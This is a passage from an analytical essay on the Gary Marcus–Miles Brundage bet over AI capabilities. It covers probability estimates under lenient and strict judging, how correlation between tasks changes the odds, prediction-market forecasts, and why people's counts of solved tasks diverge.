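To run the same calculation on the lenient verdicts, suppose "very probably" means a 90 per cent chance and "probably" a 70 per cent chance, and that AI has a 20 per cent chance with the books and 30 per cent with the screenplays. If mathematics counts as science and the results are independent, AI has about a 33 per cent chance of passing at least eight tasks in a lenient trial today. Marcus would still be the favourite, although eight of the ten verdicts go against him, because any failure on those eight tasks must be offset by a pass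 on the books or the screenplays. Brundage has another year, so his chance of winning the bet is higher than this.

### How correlation changes the odds

The results are not fully independent, because a better model will probably do better at several tasks, and a strict judge will probably be strict about more than one. This can help either man, depending on which tasks' results are correlated. The examples below all start from the 40 per cent chance in the first row of the table.

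If the seven easier tasks all succeed or fail together, Brundage's chance rises from 40 to 59 per cent, because he needs nearly all of them and success on one then means success on the rest. If only the three prize-level tasks succeed or fail together, his chance falls to 29 per cent, because he needs just one of them and three separate chances are better than one shared chance.

The judges' strictness affects all ten tasks at once. Suppose there are equal chances of two panels:

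| | Lenient panel | Strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each of the seven easier tasks | 98% | 82% |
| Chance on each of the three prize-level tasks | 50% | 10% |
| Brundage's chance of winning | 82% | 8% |

The chances still average 90 per cent for each easier task and 30 per cent for each harder one, and Brundage's overall chance is 45 per cent, close to the original 40. But his chance differs greatly between the panels. In this example, a forecaster would learn more from finding out who the judges were than from finding out that AI had certainly passed any one of the seven easier tasks.

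### What forecasters expected

Forecasters on Metaculus favoured Marcus at first. In January 2025 they gave him an 83 per cent chance of winning and Brundage 17 per cent. With a 17 per cent chance of winning, someone who took Brundage's side of an ordinary bet at ten to one would lose more than $16,000 on average. Yet Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks on Marcus's 2022 list before 2030. That list had no prize-level tasks, and its deadline was two years later than the bet's.

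In September 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 28 per cent chance that any AI would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to the list of related questions on *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four by then. *2025 in AI predictions* later scored his forecast as correct, on the grounds that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four of the ten.

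The same reviewer rated Brundage less favorably. Brundage had predicted that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, would arrive in 2025, and the reviewer judged this "likely false". But Brundage also expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", and that forecast still has a year left.

Forecasts from early 2025 now look too cautious, especially about mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent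 chance of solving one by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast something similar in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

*2025 in AI predictions* found the opposite pattern, with most of the forecasts it checked too optimistic. The two reviews can be reconciled because they checked different kinds of forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* collected striking public predictions about 2025, which tend to come from people who expect rapid progress. Todd covered a longer period and included surveys of researchers, the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Todd found that company leaders were usually only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

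Todd's findings are a good reason to think that 17 per cent was too low for Brundage, since faster progress towards mathematical discoveries improves his chance on Task 9. They are much less informative about books and screenplays, because Todd mainly compared forecasts with test scores, company revenue and mathematical results, none of which measures whether a novel is good.

### How the counts came to differ

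On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was answering Elon Musk, who had just predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, the bet's deadline. Marcus pointed out that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels, but he did not go through the tasks one by one. Brundage does not seem to have published his own count.

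Marcus's number matches the strict verdicts, but the same evidence also supports other reasonable counts. Someone who accepted only the lenient verdicts marked "very probably" would count four. Someone who also accepted those marked "probably" would count seven, or eight if they included the mathematical discoveries.

Part of the difference is over how to count tasks that nobody has tested. Marcus has long urged people not to trust demonstrations until outsiders can examine the product, so he has a principled reason to count an untested task as undone. Under the feasibility clause, however, the judges must estimate what a system could do with a reasonable budget. This alone could change the verdict on obituaries and briefs, because the systems already exist and mostly just need someone to organize a test.

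People may also have different systems in mind. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will remember the times it invented a fact, and Marcus often writes about such failures. The bet is about the best system a careful team could assemble, with a citation checker, good sources and several attempts. A lawyer who has just caught a chatbot inventing a case can be right about that chatbot and still underestimate what such a team could do on Task 5.

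People also disagree, more fundamentally, about what success means. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people confuse performance on individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole. Someone who accepts this will want to know whether a system understood a film, not just whether it answered questions about it, and will look for unusual cases where it fails.

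That is a fair objection to calling a system generally intelligent after one impressive result. It is harder to use against Brundage, because the bet is about whether AI "can perform" the tasks, and Marcus agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A judge can still test whether a success is real with unusual cases, such as an odd film or an unfamiliar kind of game. But if the system handles those too, its lack of humanlike understanding would not be a reason to mark the task as undone.
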